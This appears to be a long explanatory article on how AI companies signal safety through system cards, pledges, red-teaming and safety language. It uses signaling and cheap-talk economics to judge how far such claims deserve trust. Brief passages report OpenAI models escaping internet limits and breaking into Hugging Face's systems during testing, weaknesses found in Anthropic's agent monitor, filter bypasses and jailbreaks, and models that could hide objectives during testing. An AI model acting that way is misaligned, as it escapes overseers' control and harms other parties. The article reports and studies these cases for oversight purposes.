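# Safety signaling in AI: how labels, documents and public claims invite trust before verification

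## What a safety signal is and why people rely on one

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) make many public claims about its safety, and few people who hear those claims can test them. A safety signal is anything a developer or institution says or visibly does that leads others to believe an AI system or its maker is safe. The sender is the party that gives the signal, and the receiver is the party that forms a belief or acts because of it. A receiver might be a hospital choosing a chatbot or a ministry deciding whether the industry needs a new law.

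The terms come from game theory. In the simplest case, a sender sees how a coin landed, and a receiver has to infer the result from the sender's message. When both want the receiver to get it right, they eventually settle on a shared code. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applied this model to AI companies and treated every observable output as a possible signal, including what a company chooses not to say. A company with a product to sell does not always want the receiver to know the truth, but Rosenstock warned against reading bad intent into every misleading signal, since the sender may have had no particular message in mind.

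Safety signals include words such as "responsible" in an advertisement, labels such as certificates, and scores on safety tests. They also include documents such as the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Developers make promises about what they will do if a future model proves dangerous, and they occasionally show restraint, such as by holding back a model that is ready to sell. Some of these signals are as easy for a careless company to produce as for a careful one, which affects how much anyone can learn from them.

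A signal that points to anything definite points to a safety property, which is a specific, testable feature of a system or organisation. "Our chatbot refuses at least 99% of the 2,000 requests on this list about making explosives" names such a property, while "Our chatbot is safe" does not. Verification means that someone other than the party making the claim checks the property, with enough access to find the claim false. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "audit" for checks in which outsiders have deep and secure access to information that the company does not publish.

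Most of the signals come from frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whose general-purpose systems are at most about a year behind the best. Outside evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test those systems, usually with the developer's permission. Government institutes do similar testing. The American one, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, relies on voluntary agreements, which by May 2026 covered Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Watchdog groups collect and grade what companies disclose, and some also send companies questionnaires, as the Future of Life Institute did for its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

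### The information gap

A developer knows what went into a model's training, which tests its staff ran, what they found, and what has gone wrong inside the company since. Customers, regulators, investors and job applicants see mainly what the company publishes. Brundage and colleagues complain that this material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, and rarely lets readers tell whether the conclusions apply more widely or whether anyone softened or withheld bad results.

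Some of the most telling facts about an AI company's safety concern its internal work rather than any product. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI models, during internal testing, got around limits on their internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A customer trying out ChatGPT could not have learned about the weak controls behind that incident. Most outside evaluators couldn't have either, because they typically reach a model through an API, the kind of connection that customers' own software uses.

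Even after using a product for a long time, people may be unable to judge some of its qualities. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons. Some qualities, called credence attributes, show only as a pattern over many cases. A rejected job applicant cannot tell from one decision whether a hiring system is biased, but someone with ten thousand of its decisions might. Other qualities, called Potemkin attributes, can never be observed from outside because they concern how the company worked, such as how thoroughly it tested the system before release. Users can also easily miss rare failures. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations, a person who held 1,000 conversations with it would have a 99% chance of never seeing the fault.

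In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small market to test how people behave when they can't see the quality of an AI system. In each round, participants did a task such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and could either decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Some of the systems were lemons, the economist's word for goods whose defects the buyer cannot see. With no information about quality, people used the AI too little when lemons were few and too much when lemons were common, and they learned only a little from experience. Other participants saw each system's accuracy from the start, though not the quality of the data behind it. This steered many of them away from the lemons, and the gain made up for a doubling of the number of lemons. Even with full information, participants handed only about 58% of decisions to systems that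 were right nine times out of ten.

So relying on a partial signal can be reasonable. But the labels in this experiment were true, and described accuracy, not safety. Real sellers choose what to show, and Erlei and colleagues note that sellers have reason to show the favourable parts and hide the rest.

A developer can also make a safety claim sincerely and be wrong, because it does not know everything about its own systems. Charnock and colleagues report that in March 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

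### What the receivers decide

Business customers use safety signals to decide which AI system to buy and what to trust it with. Few can run their own tests of a frontier model, and a supplier's reputation is easier to learn about. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, reports that corporate buyers have taken Anthropic's safety-first image as assurance that its models carry less risk than competitors' do, and that engineers and safety researchers are also drawn to that image. Job applicants have a personal stake in such signals because they must accept or decline an offer before seeing much of how the company works.

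Investors also rely on safety signals. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights the filing's warning that the company's own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The filing also lists the reputation of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a business risk, which suggests that much of the company's value depends on people believing him. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, though these disclosures could also be read as candid.

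A regulator decides whether to write binding rules or let companies' own commitments stand. Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too slowly may expose citizens to harm, while those that act without technical understanding may act badly. A company's published assurance is tempting in that position because it is already available.

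Waiting for verification is not much easier for anyone else. Customers could watch for failures after release, but as *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out, this leaves them and the public exposed to those failures. Brundage and colleagues also expect some audit findings to become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change a model and the software around it. Some insurers, who might be expected to wait for proof before committing money, have refused to cover AI harms at all.

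The general public is harder to persuade. Gioino cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans said they trust AI only rarely or sometimes. Gioino argues that constant talk of safety reminds people of danger, much as airlines found before they dropped the word "safe" from their advertising. But the poll measured trust in AI in general, so it cannot show that Anthropic's message caused the distrust. Amodei attributes the distrust to the industry's failure so far to deliver the benefits it has promised.

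### A worked example

Suppose a company announces, "This model was red-teamed by outside experts and is our safest yet." Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. This announcement is invented, but real ones are similar. One developer wrote of its "strong network" of red teamers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that company 10% for open-ended testing by outsiders and asked it to describe the method and the team's expertise. A reader of the invented announcement would want to know at least the following.

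- Which experts? Answering the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI named the testers of its o3 model: the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Other announcements are vaguer, and Brundage and colleagues found that developers sometimes use outside evaluators without naming them at all.
- What access did they have, and for how long? Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, explain the trade-off. Testers who get an early version without safeguards can learn about the model's underlying abilities, but not how the finished product will behave. Testers of the released product see the real safeguards, only by then the public is using it too. Time matters as well: Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, describe testers on a time limit who kept returning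 to one kind of harm because the model produced it easily.
- Which harms did they look for? Someone hunting for help with cyberattacks may learn nothing about how the model talks to a suicidal teenager. The advice in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is to state which risks a test covers and in what settings its results apply.
- Safer than what? "Our safest yet" compares the model only with the company's earlier ones, which may have been poor. A fair comparison also needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for each system, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). And a newer model could refuse bad requests more often yet do more damage when it complies, because it is more capable.
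- What did they find? Feffer and colleagues looked at six red-teaming exercises, and in only three had the organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour.
- What did the company change? Testers of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, found that "visual synonyms" (roughly, descriptions of things that look like the forbidden thing) got past its block on sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened the block before release. Had OpenAI left the hole open, it could still have said truthfully that outside experts had red-teamed the system.

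Developers sometimes have good reason to withhold findings. A published recipe for getting round a safeguard helps attackers, and companies have withheld findings on national security for that reason. Developers also have a fair case for using outside testers, who Ahmad and colleagues argue bring knowledge the company lacks and reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. But external testing is also meant to build trust. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says that outside assessments help validate safety claims and that it also aims to "foster trust". Feffer and colleagues concluded that public talk of red-teaming did more to soothe regulators than to offer a concrete solution, a complaint close to what critics now call safetywashing. They based this on published accounts of early exercises, and OpenAI's answers about o3 show that a developer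 can disclose more when it wants to.

### True, supported, checkable

People can easily confuse whether a safety claim is true with whether the evidence supports it or whether an outsider can check it. The invented company's model may be its safest even if nobody tested it properly. Or the company may have run excellent tests but kept the records private, so the evidence supports the claim but no outsider can tell. It might also publish everything, so that any competent laboratory can rerun the tests and find the claim false.

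In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) call a safety claim "fragile assurance" if outsiders cannot reproducibly check it or if it goes further than its evidence supports. They accept that such a claim may be true and useful, but they object that people routinely give it more weight than the evidence justifies.

Broader claims need more evidence. Nine countries and the European Union work together on testing methods in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to define exactly what they are measuring before they start, because the definition limits what anyone can claim from the result. A test with 2,000 requests about explosives supports a claim about those requests and, with some further argument,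 about similar ones, but it is not enough to call a system "safe". Even the narrow claim may fail in use. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* lists among the report's findings that tests before release do not always predict behaviour in the real world.

Good test results do very little to settle some claims. Suppose a developer claims that its model has no hidden objectives and cites thousands of conversations in which the model behaved well. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. Two developers could therefore publish the same claim based on identical results, and one of them could be wrong.

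## When a signal separates careful developers from careless ones

When two developers make the same safety claim but one had to give up more to make it, that difference can help a customer decide which to trust. Economists developed much of the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s while studying job applicants and sellers. It applies fairly well to AI companies, although some of its conditions are hard to meet in AI.

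### Spence's condition

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) showed how a diploma could raise a worker's pay even if the worker learned nothing useful in earning it. In the simplest version, one kind of worker produces 1 unit of value for an employer and another produces 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart at the interview. A given amount of education requires twice as much effort or money from the less productive workers.

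Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone who has finished a certain course and 1 to everyone else. The course costs a productive worker 0.75 and a less productive one 1.5. Only the productive workers enrol, because the extra 1 in pay covers their cost but not the others', so employers can tell from the diploma who is productive. If the course were so easy that it cost the less productive workers under 1, everyone would take it. If it cost even the productive workers more than 1, nobody would. Employers would learn nothing in either case. The cost of the signal has to fall as the quality of the sender rises, which *Signalling (economics)*, an encyclopedia article, calls the critical assumption.

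A safety signal separates careful AI developers from careless ones when it costs the careless more and the reward for being believed lies between the two costs. Suppose a hospital contract is worth $10 million to a developer that seems careful. An advertising campaign about safety costs any developer $9 million, so both kinds would buy it and the hospital couldn't tell them apart. Opening the company's records to inspectors might cost a careful developer $2 million in staff time. A careless one would have to fix its practices first or lose business when the inspectors reported, and might expect to end up $15 million worse off. Only the careful developer would then gain by opening its records, so the hospital could distinguish the two, even though inspection costs the careful developer less than advertising.

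A signal can separate careful developers from careless ones even when both appear to pay the same price. Suppose each developer puts up $50 million, which it forfeits if an independent laboratory finds its safety claim false. A careful developer with a 2% chance of failing expects to lose $1 million, while a careless one with a 40% chance expects to lose $20 million. Most of the costly signals that matter in AI penalize the sender mainly if its claim turns out to be false, so they work only if someone can test the claim.

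A careful developer may also not need to signal. Kurlat and Scheuer (2020), in *Signaling to Experts*, modelled a job market in which some employers have better information than others. They found that some of the best workers skip the education that would signal their ability and go to the employers who can recognise it anyway. A small AI company might likewise not seek a certificate if its customers employ engineers who can judge its safety themselves.

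### How far one signal should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the size of the effect. Take 100 developers, 40 of them careful. Suppose that 90% of the careful ones and 80% of the careless ones publish a safety pledge. That makes 36 careful and 48 careless companies with a pledge, so the chance that a company with a pledge is careful is

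0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.36 / 0.84 ≈ 43%.

A customer who knew nothing about a company would have put the chance at 40%. Seeing the pledge should raise that to about 43%.

If the pledge were replaced with a signal that only 10% of careless developers could send, the same 36 careful companies would send it, along with 6 careless ones. The estimated chance that a sender is careful would rise to 36 out of 42, or about 86%, entirely because fewer careless companies could send the signal.

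A missing pledge deserves more attention than a published one when nearly every company publishes one, because a receiver learns little from seeing such a common signal. In the original example, only 4 of the 16 companies without a pledge are careful, so the estimated chance that a company without one is careful falls from 40% to 25%.

Weak signals can add up if they are independent. Five signals as weak as the pledge would lift the estimate from 40% to about 55%. But one communications department can produce a pledge, a set of principles and a reassuring blog post in the same week. These amount to one signal, and a customer who counts them as three will raise the estimate too far.

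These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. People do not even agree on which developers are careful. The arithmetic is still useful because it draws attention to how many careless companies could have sent the same message, which receivers easily overlook.

### Cheap talk

A pledge is cheap talk if a careless company can publish it as easily as a careful one. Economists usually reserve the term for messages that cost nothing to send. Such messages can still be informative if the sender and receiver want similar things. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that when the two sides' interests only partly overlap, the sender in effect reports a range containing the true value, but not the value itself.

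Suppose, for example, that a system's safety score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A hospital wants to trust the system as much as it deserves, and the developer wants the hospital to trust it 10 points more. Exact reports cannot last, because a developer with a score of 50 would report 60, the hospital would learn to subtract 10, and the developer would then report 70.

Two rough messages can last, though, if developers say "low" for anything under 30 and "high" for anything above. The hospital then sets its trust at the middle of the band it hears, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". A developer at 30 would like a trust level of 40, which is 25 points from both, so it has no preference. Developers above 30 do better with "high" and those below do better with "low", so nobody gains by lying.

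If the developer wanted only 5 extra points of trust, three bands could still be credible. If it wanted 25 or more, none could, and the hospital should ignore what the developer says, which economists call babbling. *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, describes the two extremes: the sender can reveal everything when both sides want the same thing, and talk achieves no more than babbling when one side's gain is the other's loss.

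An AI developer is somewhere between those extremes. A disaster would hurt the company as well as the public, so even its statements that take no effort to make have some value. Their interests diverge over sales and funding, where a company may want as much trust as it can get, however safe its system is. Such a company would say "high" at every score, which would make the word meaningless. In the model, vague safety language can also have an innocent explanation, because even a sender who never lies may not be believed if it says anything more precise.

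### What silence should mean

A sender in Crawford and Sobel's model can lie freely. Kartik explains in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* that Grossman and Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, instead assumed that a sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Under that assumption, receivers should treat silence as bad news.

Suppose five developers have systems that would score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a safety test. Each developer knows its own score, while customers know the five scores but not which developer has which. If all five stayed silent, customers would assume each system scored the average, 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 would gain by publishing. Customers would then assume the other three averaged 30, so the developer with 50 would publish too. The remaining two would average 20, so the developer with 30 would publish as well. Only the developer with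 10 would stay silent, and customers could infer its score from its silence.

If this argument held for AI, regulators would hardly need to require disclosure, because every company except the worst would volunteer it. The argument holds only if disclosure is cheap, lies can be detected and receivers notice when a company says nothing.

Publishing a routine result a company already has, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests, has few drawbacks. Publishing details of what a model can do for a bioweapons programme or a hacker has greater ones, and CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* lists tensions between transparency, privacy and security among the downsides of signalling. Even a moderate downside changes which companies publish. If publishing were as unwelcome as losing 15 points, the developer with 30 would stay silent, because an effective 15 is worse than the 20 that customers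 assume of silent companies. The silent companies would then include a middling one as well as the worst.

For silence to suggest a bad score, the company must also have run the test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 reports that the model finished training in August 2022 and that the company evaluated, adversarially tested and repeatedly improved it from then on. A developer that skipped such work would have no bad score to hide, so its silence would suggest carelessness but would not show whether its model was safe.

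Detecting lies is harder still. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Centre for AI Security and Safety, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the reporting is, not the models themselves. Outsiders can use such a review to show that a number comes without the details needed to check it, but they can't use it to show that the number is wrong.

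Employees are better placed to know whether a safety claim is true, but speaking up can cost them money. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, describes exit agreements under which former OpenAI staff could lose equity they had already earned if they disparaged the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, gave up equity to avoid signing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Whether or not OpenAI would have enforced the provision, a safety claim is less informative when the people most able to contradict it have a financial reason to keep quiet.

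Kartik describes a continuum with situations where lying carries no penalty at one end and situations where lying is impossible at the other. Safety claims about AI fall somewhere along it, and legal liability for false statements moves them towards the end where lying is impossible.

Some receivers notice what a developer leaves out. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave the company zero on disclosure of how it acquired the training data for its o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI's system card had one sentence on the subject, mentioning public information, material from partners, and data from users and human trainers, which a casual reader might have taken for an answer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes a company survey with 34 questions, 16 of them about whistleblower policies, so readers can compare a company's answers with the full list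 of questions. The index also rewards openness, and Anthropic earned the highest overall grade partly through "relatively strong transparency".

Most people who use a chatbot will never read either index. Suppose that half of all customers don't notice when a developer stays silent, and still assume a score of 50. If the developer with 30 stays silent, that half will assume 50 and the rest will assume 20, for an average of 35, which is better than admitting to 30. When a model comes out without a system card, even attentive customers cannot tell whether the company is hiding something or is just late.

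The argument that a signal separates careful developers from careless ones works best for AI when a result is routine, outsiders can rerun the test, and a professional buyer is comparing suppliers. It is weak for dangerous capabilities and for anything that happens only inside the company.

### How signals lose their meaning

In the models so far, everyone knows roughly what a signal means. Rosenstock, who used the broader term "beneficence signaling", was more interested in how signals gain and lose their meaning.

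How well a signal separates careful developers from careless ones depends largely on how easy it is to fake. Some gazelles jump high when they see a predator, which shows that they would be hard to catch, and a slow gazelle can't jump that high. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, but some harmless frogs have evolved the same colours. A statement of ethical principles is like the frog's colours, because a careless company can publish one too. Letting outsiders repeat a safety test on the released model is more like the gazelle's jump, because the model has to pass the test.

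Rosenstock treats cost and fakeability as two views of the same thing. In earlier work with O'Connor, Rosenstock modelled players who repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or betray each other and could apologise after a betrayal. Cooperation could survive if false apologies were costly or difficult to fake. It also needed some players to be willing to accept an apology before they had proof that it was sincere, and the same players to keep meeting. Customers who renew a contract every year are in that position, but people who will feel a model's effects only once, in an emergency, are not.

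Context changes what a signal means. A shopper who finds 2 kg of rice in a "5 kg" bag will blame the shop but still trust kilograms, because most people use the unit honestly. Vaguer measures such as "bushel" are easier to shrink a little at a time, and the terms "responsible" and "red-teamed" are vague in the same way. Companies may also gain trust, on purpose or by accident, by publishing their claims through academic or government channels, where readers expect information to be shared in good faith. A developer that shows only its good scores can mislead without saying anything untrue, because readers tend to assume that it has told them what they need to know.

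A signal can also become less informative even if its wording stays the same. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Colonial officials in India are said to have offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding cobras. In the Bayes example, a safety signal that 10% of careless developers can send raises the estimate to 86%. If customers begin to reward the signal and 40% of careless developers learn to produce it, the estimate falls to 60%, and at 80% it is back to 43%. As a defence, Rosenstock suggests relying on a variety of measures, since a company will find it harder to game all of them at once.

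A safety signal can mislead even when nobody lies. The staff who write a company's ethical principles may mean every word, while other people, under pressure from investors and competitors, decide what the company does. The principles are then useless for predicting the company's behaviour. Rosenstock concludes that outsiders cannot detect intentions and should look for signals that accompany good conduct. That is sensible, but the paper offers a framework without measuring which AI signals meet this test. Most of the work is still to be done.

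### Four kinds of cost

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), took a more practical approach. It borrowed four kinds of costly signal from research on how states convince each other that they mean what they say.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
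| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens afterwards | A large investment in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Over time, after the signal begins | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance of earning some of it back | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

Spence's condition applies to testing facilities, interpretability research and public commitments. A testing facility costs a careless company as much as a careful one, so the spending helps tell them apart only if the careless company has less use for the facility. Interpretability research is a better signal in this respect if it mainly benefits developers that act on the findings. A public commitment carries no penalty unless the company breaks it, so its value as a signal depends on who would notice a breach and what they could do about it.

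In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) used the same four mechanisms to ask how the United States could assure other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They saw two main difficulties: a penalty that looks large today may look trivial once breaking the promise would bring enormous power, and the people who made the promise may leave or change their minds. Companies face both problems too. A developer might keep a safety pledge when breaking it would earn $10 million but abandon it for $10 billion, or after a new board takes over. Patell and Guest were more hopeful about measures that change a sender's incentives than about those that only convey information, because an aggressive sender can behave well until it is close to getting what it wants. The measures they preferred are technically difficult and may cost more than politicians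 would accept.

### GPT-4's system card and the delay of Claude

In their CSET report, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner also compared two signals from AI companies. One was the system card that OpenAI released with its GPT-4 model in March 2023. Researchers who wanted to understand the model's risks thought well of it, but the three authors judged it less successful at showing a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety.

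The report attributed this to OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT four months earlier as a fairly inconspicuous "research preview". Many of OpenAI's customers were already using the underlying model, GPT-3.5, which is presumably why the company saw no need to publish testing as detailed as it later did for GPT-4. ChatGPT's success alarmed competitors. Google created a "green lane" to get products through its reviews faster, and the result looked much like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. People could draw conclusions from the launch even though OpenAI had not meant it as a statement about safety.

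Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similarly capable. The report classed this as an installment cost because Anthropic accepted that it might lose revenue it could not recover later. It concluded that the delay had made the company's commitment to safety more credible. Claude came out by invitation in the same week as GPT-4, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Spring?* (2023).

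The delay is better evidence than a pledge would have been, because Anthropic gave up a chance to be first. But a careless company might also have waited, perhaps because its product was unfinished or it was short of computing power, and outsiders could not easily rule that out. OpenAI also waited about seven months between finishing GPT-4's training and releasing it, and spent that time on testing and improvements. Unlike Anthropic, though, it launched ChatGPT during its wait and set off the rush that Anthropic's delay was supposed to help prevent. The delay also isn't directly comparable to a system card, which describes a model rather than a company's decision. Even an excellent card could reveal little about what its publisher will do next.

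Toner was on OpenAI's board when the paper appeared in October 2023. In an email to colleagues seen by The New York Times, Altman complained that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's. He called it dangerous to the company at a time when the Federal Trade Commission, an American regulator, was investigating OpenAI's use of data. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Spence's condition supports that point. Directors normally have reason to protect their company, so outsiders take their criticism more seriously than a competitor's. Toner defended the paper as academic work on how hard it is for the public to understand the intentions of countries and companies that develop AI.

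Accounts of what followed come largely from Altman's critics and from unnamed sources. The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023) cites people familiar with the conversations who said Altman had misrepresented directors' views to one another and suggested that others agreed Toner should resign. Toner later said publicly that Altman had lied to board members to push her out, and that the board was already discussing whether to fire him. OpenAI did not respond when Hetzner asked for comment. The board fired Altman that November, but he returned within days and Toner then left.

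Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified about the episode in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports the allegation that Altman lied to a fellow director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with Altman against Musk, but Musk's claims did not depend on who had said what about Toner's paper.

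## Safety words, labels and certificates

A company that calls its model "aligned" may mean that its engineers trained the model in a certain way, that they wanted it to follow people's wishes, or that it does follow them. The first is a procedure, the second an intention and the third an outcome. Readers mostly care about outcomes, so they can easily mistake a description of what the company's staff did for a claim about how the model behaves. Other common safety words are ambiguous in the same way.

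| Word | What the company may mean | What a reader may hear |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The model passed the tests that company policy requires | It won't hurt anyone |
| Aligned | Engineers trained it on people's preferences | It wants what its users want |
| Responsible | The company intends to take harms into account | The company will answer for any harm |
| Guardrails | Software screens some requests and answers | Dangerous answers can't get through |
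| Red-teamed | Somebody spent time attacking it | No serious flaws are left |

Each statement in the middle column could be true even if the one beside it is false. The word "guardrails" is especially misleading, because a guardrail on a road stops a car, while a chatbot's guardrail is usually a filter that sometimes makes mistakes. Even cryptographic proof that the filter ran would not show that it made the right decision.

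### What "aligned" usually means

In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) describe the most common alignment procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People first write good answers to a set of prompts, and engineers train the model to imitate those answers. People then rank several answers to the same prompt, and the engineers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. Finally, the original model answers new prompts, and the engineers adjust it towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

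Training a model on human rankings can go wrong at each stage. The people doing the ranking may be careless, biased or confused by a hard comparison. The reward model may learn the wrong pattern from their choices. And no set of rankings can cover every harmful thing a general-purpose model can do. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that the procedure fits a model to a job, such as following instructions, and cannot guarantee safety. A company that completes every step can still truthfully call its model aligned.

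Testing can't fully verify that a system is safe. Even an ordinary program with 30 yes-or-no branches has more than a billion possible paths, so testers can try only a sample and have to guess about the rest. Language models are even harder to test. Users have found many jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules, and researchers have automated the search for text strings that do the same to several different models. Where customers can train a model further, fewer than 100 examples may be enough to undo its alignment.

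### Why people accepted the claims anyway

Spelda and Stritecky draw on security studies to explain why governments and the public came to accept safety claims based on tools that guarantee so little. Scholars in that field have examined how officials manage public unease about terrorism or migration. In Spelda and Stritecky's account, an AI company acknowledges a danger, points to its existing routines for dealing with it, and announces a research programme for whatever those routines can't handle. This visible activity reassures people even though the tools have not improved.

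Policymakers then adopt the same routines. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the government rescinded in January 2025, treated red-teaming as a way to find harmful capabilities. Spelda and Stritecky think the order showed that people had come to see alignment and red-teaming as sufficient for safety.

The technical half of this argument is stronger than the political half. Spelda and Stritecky cite company announcements and government documents, but these do not show what officials believed when they wrote the order. Some officials may have known the limits of red-teaming and chosen it because they had nothing better. Spelda and Stritecky concede that the outcome was "perhaps understandable" for that reason.

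A guarantee is also a high standard. Nobody can guarantee that a car or a medicine will never hurt anyone, and safeguards that sometimes fail can still prevent a lot of harm. Spelda and Stritecky mention evidence that filters trained on examples of forbidden content make jailbreaking harder, even though a mathematical result rules out a perfect filter.

They would like more small models built for narrow tasks, such as the one LinkedIn uses to match candidates with jobs. Testers can cover a short list of tasks more thoroughly, and the company can then make a modest claim that its evidence supports. Such a model would help a customer who needs only one task done, but not one who wants a general assistant.

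### How companies write about responsibility

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, looked at how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic present safety on their websites. They searched each site for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took 25 relevant documents from each. Just over half were news about policies, committees and other measures, and most of the rest were opinion pieces. Two of the researchers developed categories by reading samples independently and comparing notes, and one of them applied the categories to all 75 documents.

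In the documents, companies promised tests and safeguards but also assigned responsibility to others. They called on governments to act and on outside researchers to help, and Google warned users against putting more faith in a system's output "than is warranted". Users who cannot check the system would find that advice hard to follow.

De and colleagues found much less about accountability, by which they mean who must explain and justify harm after it happens. OpenAI declares a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity in its charter, but humanity can't sue if OpenAI breaches it. Google advised governments to be cautious about legal liability, because badly designed rules could assign blame unfairly or even reduce safety. Anthropic asked for regulation that was "as surgical as possible".

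Comparisons with other industries were common. Anthropic likened the testing of AI to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and test flights of new aircraft. It was arguing that AI needs such testing, not claiming that AI already has it. But because regulators can shut a power station or ground an aircraft, a reader might assume that somebody has similar power over a chatbot.

The companies were also open about some limits. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and that it could not predict every way people would abuse its technology. De and colleagues think such admissions leave companies room to fail. The admissions are also true, and a reader who takes them seriously will trust the product less. Google wrote that leaving some decisions about AI to companies alone would be undemocratic.

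The study has limits, most of which De and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only what three companies published, and collection ended in July 2025. The method depends on interpretation, so other researchers might have read the same passages differently. The researchers didn't ask members of the public how they understood the documents. Who pays for harm is usually settled in contracts and courts, so a blog post that leaves it out may not reveal much about a company's intentions.

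### How the meaning of "safety" widened

Two people can also agree that a company has improved safety while thinking of different harms. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) traces how this came about, starting with engineering, where a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Under this definition, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

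Concept creep is a term from psychology for the way ideas about harm expand over time. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child, but now includes a single slight between office workers. Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has expanded to cover new kinds of harm, such as discrimination, damage to democracy and human extinction, as well as milder harms. Engineers used to worry about death, injury and trauma, whereas some safety tests for chatbots now cover offensive language and effects on a user's mood.

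Expanding the meaning of "safety" has had some benefits. A definition limited to physical injury would miss other ways chatbots can harm vulnerable people. Fearnley and Habli also hope that a wider meaning will force developers to specify which harms they mean, particularly in safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use).

Critics object that the word "safety" now covers too much. After the first international AI Safety Summit, in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the American workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and retrain workers who had lost their jobs.

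A company's good news about one harm sounds to readers like good news about all of them. A developer that has taught its chatbot to stop swearing may call the new version safer, and a reader worried about biological weapons may feel relieved. A company may also devote itself to preventing a future loss of human control while its current product worsens the loneliness of teenagers who use it.

Fearnley and Habli support their case with quotations from governments, institutes and researchers, but they did not count how often people used each meaning in different years. The word may not have started in engineering and spread from there, since some of the people worried about human extinction came to the subject through philosophy rather than factory accidents. Either way, "safety" now has several meanings, and companies rarely say which one they mean.

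### What an institute's name reveals

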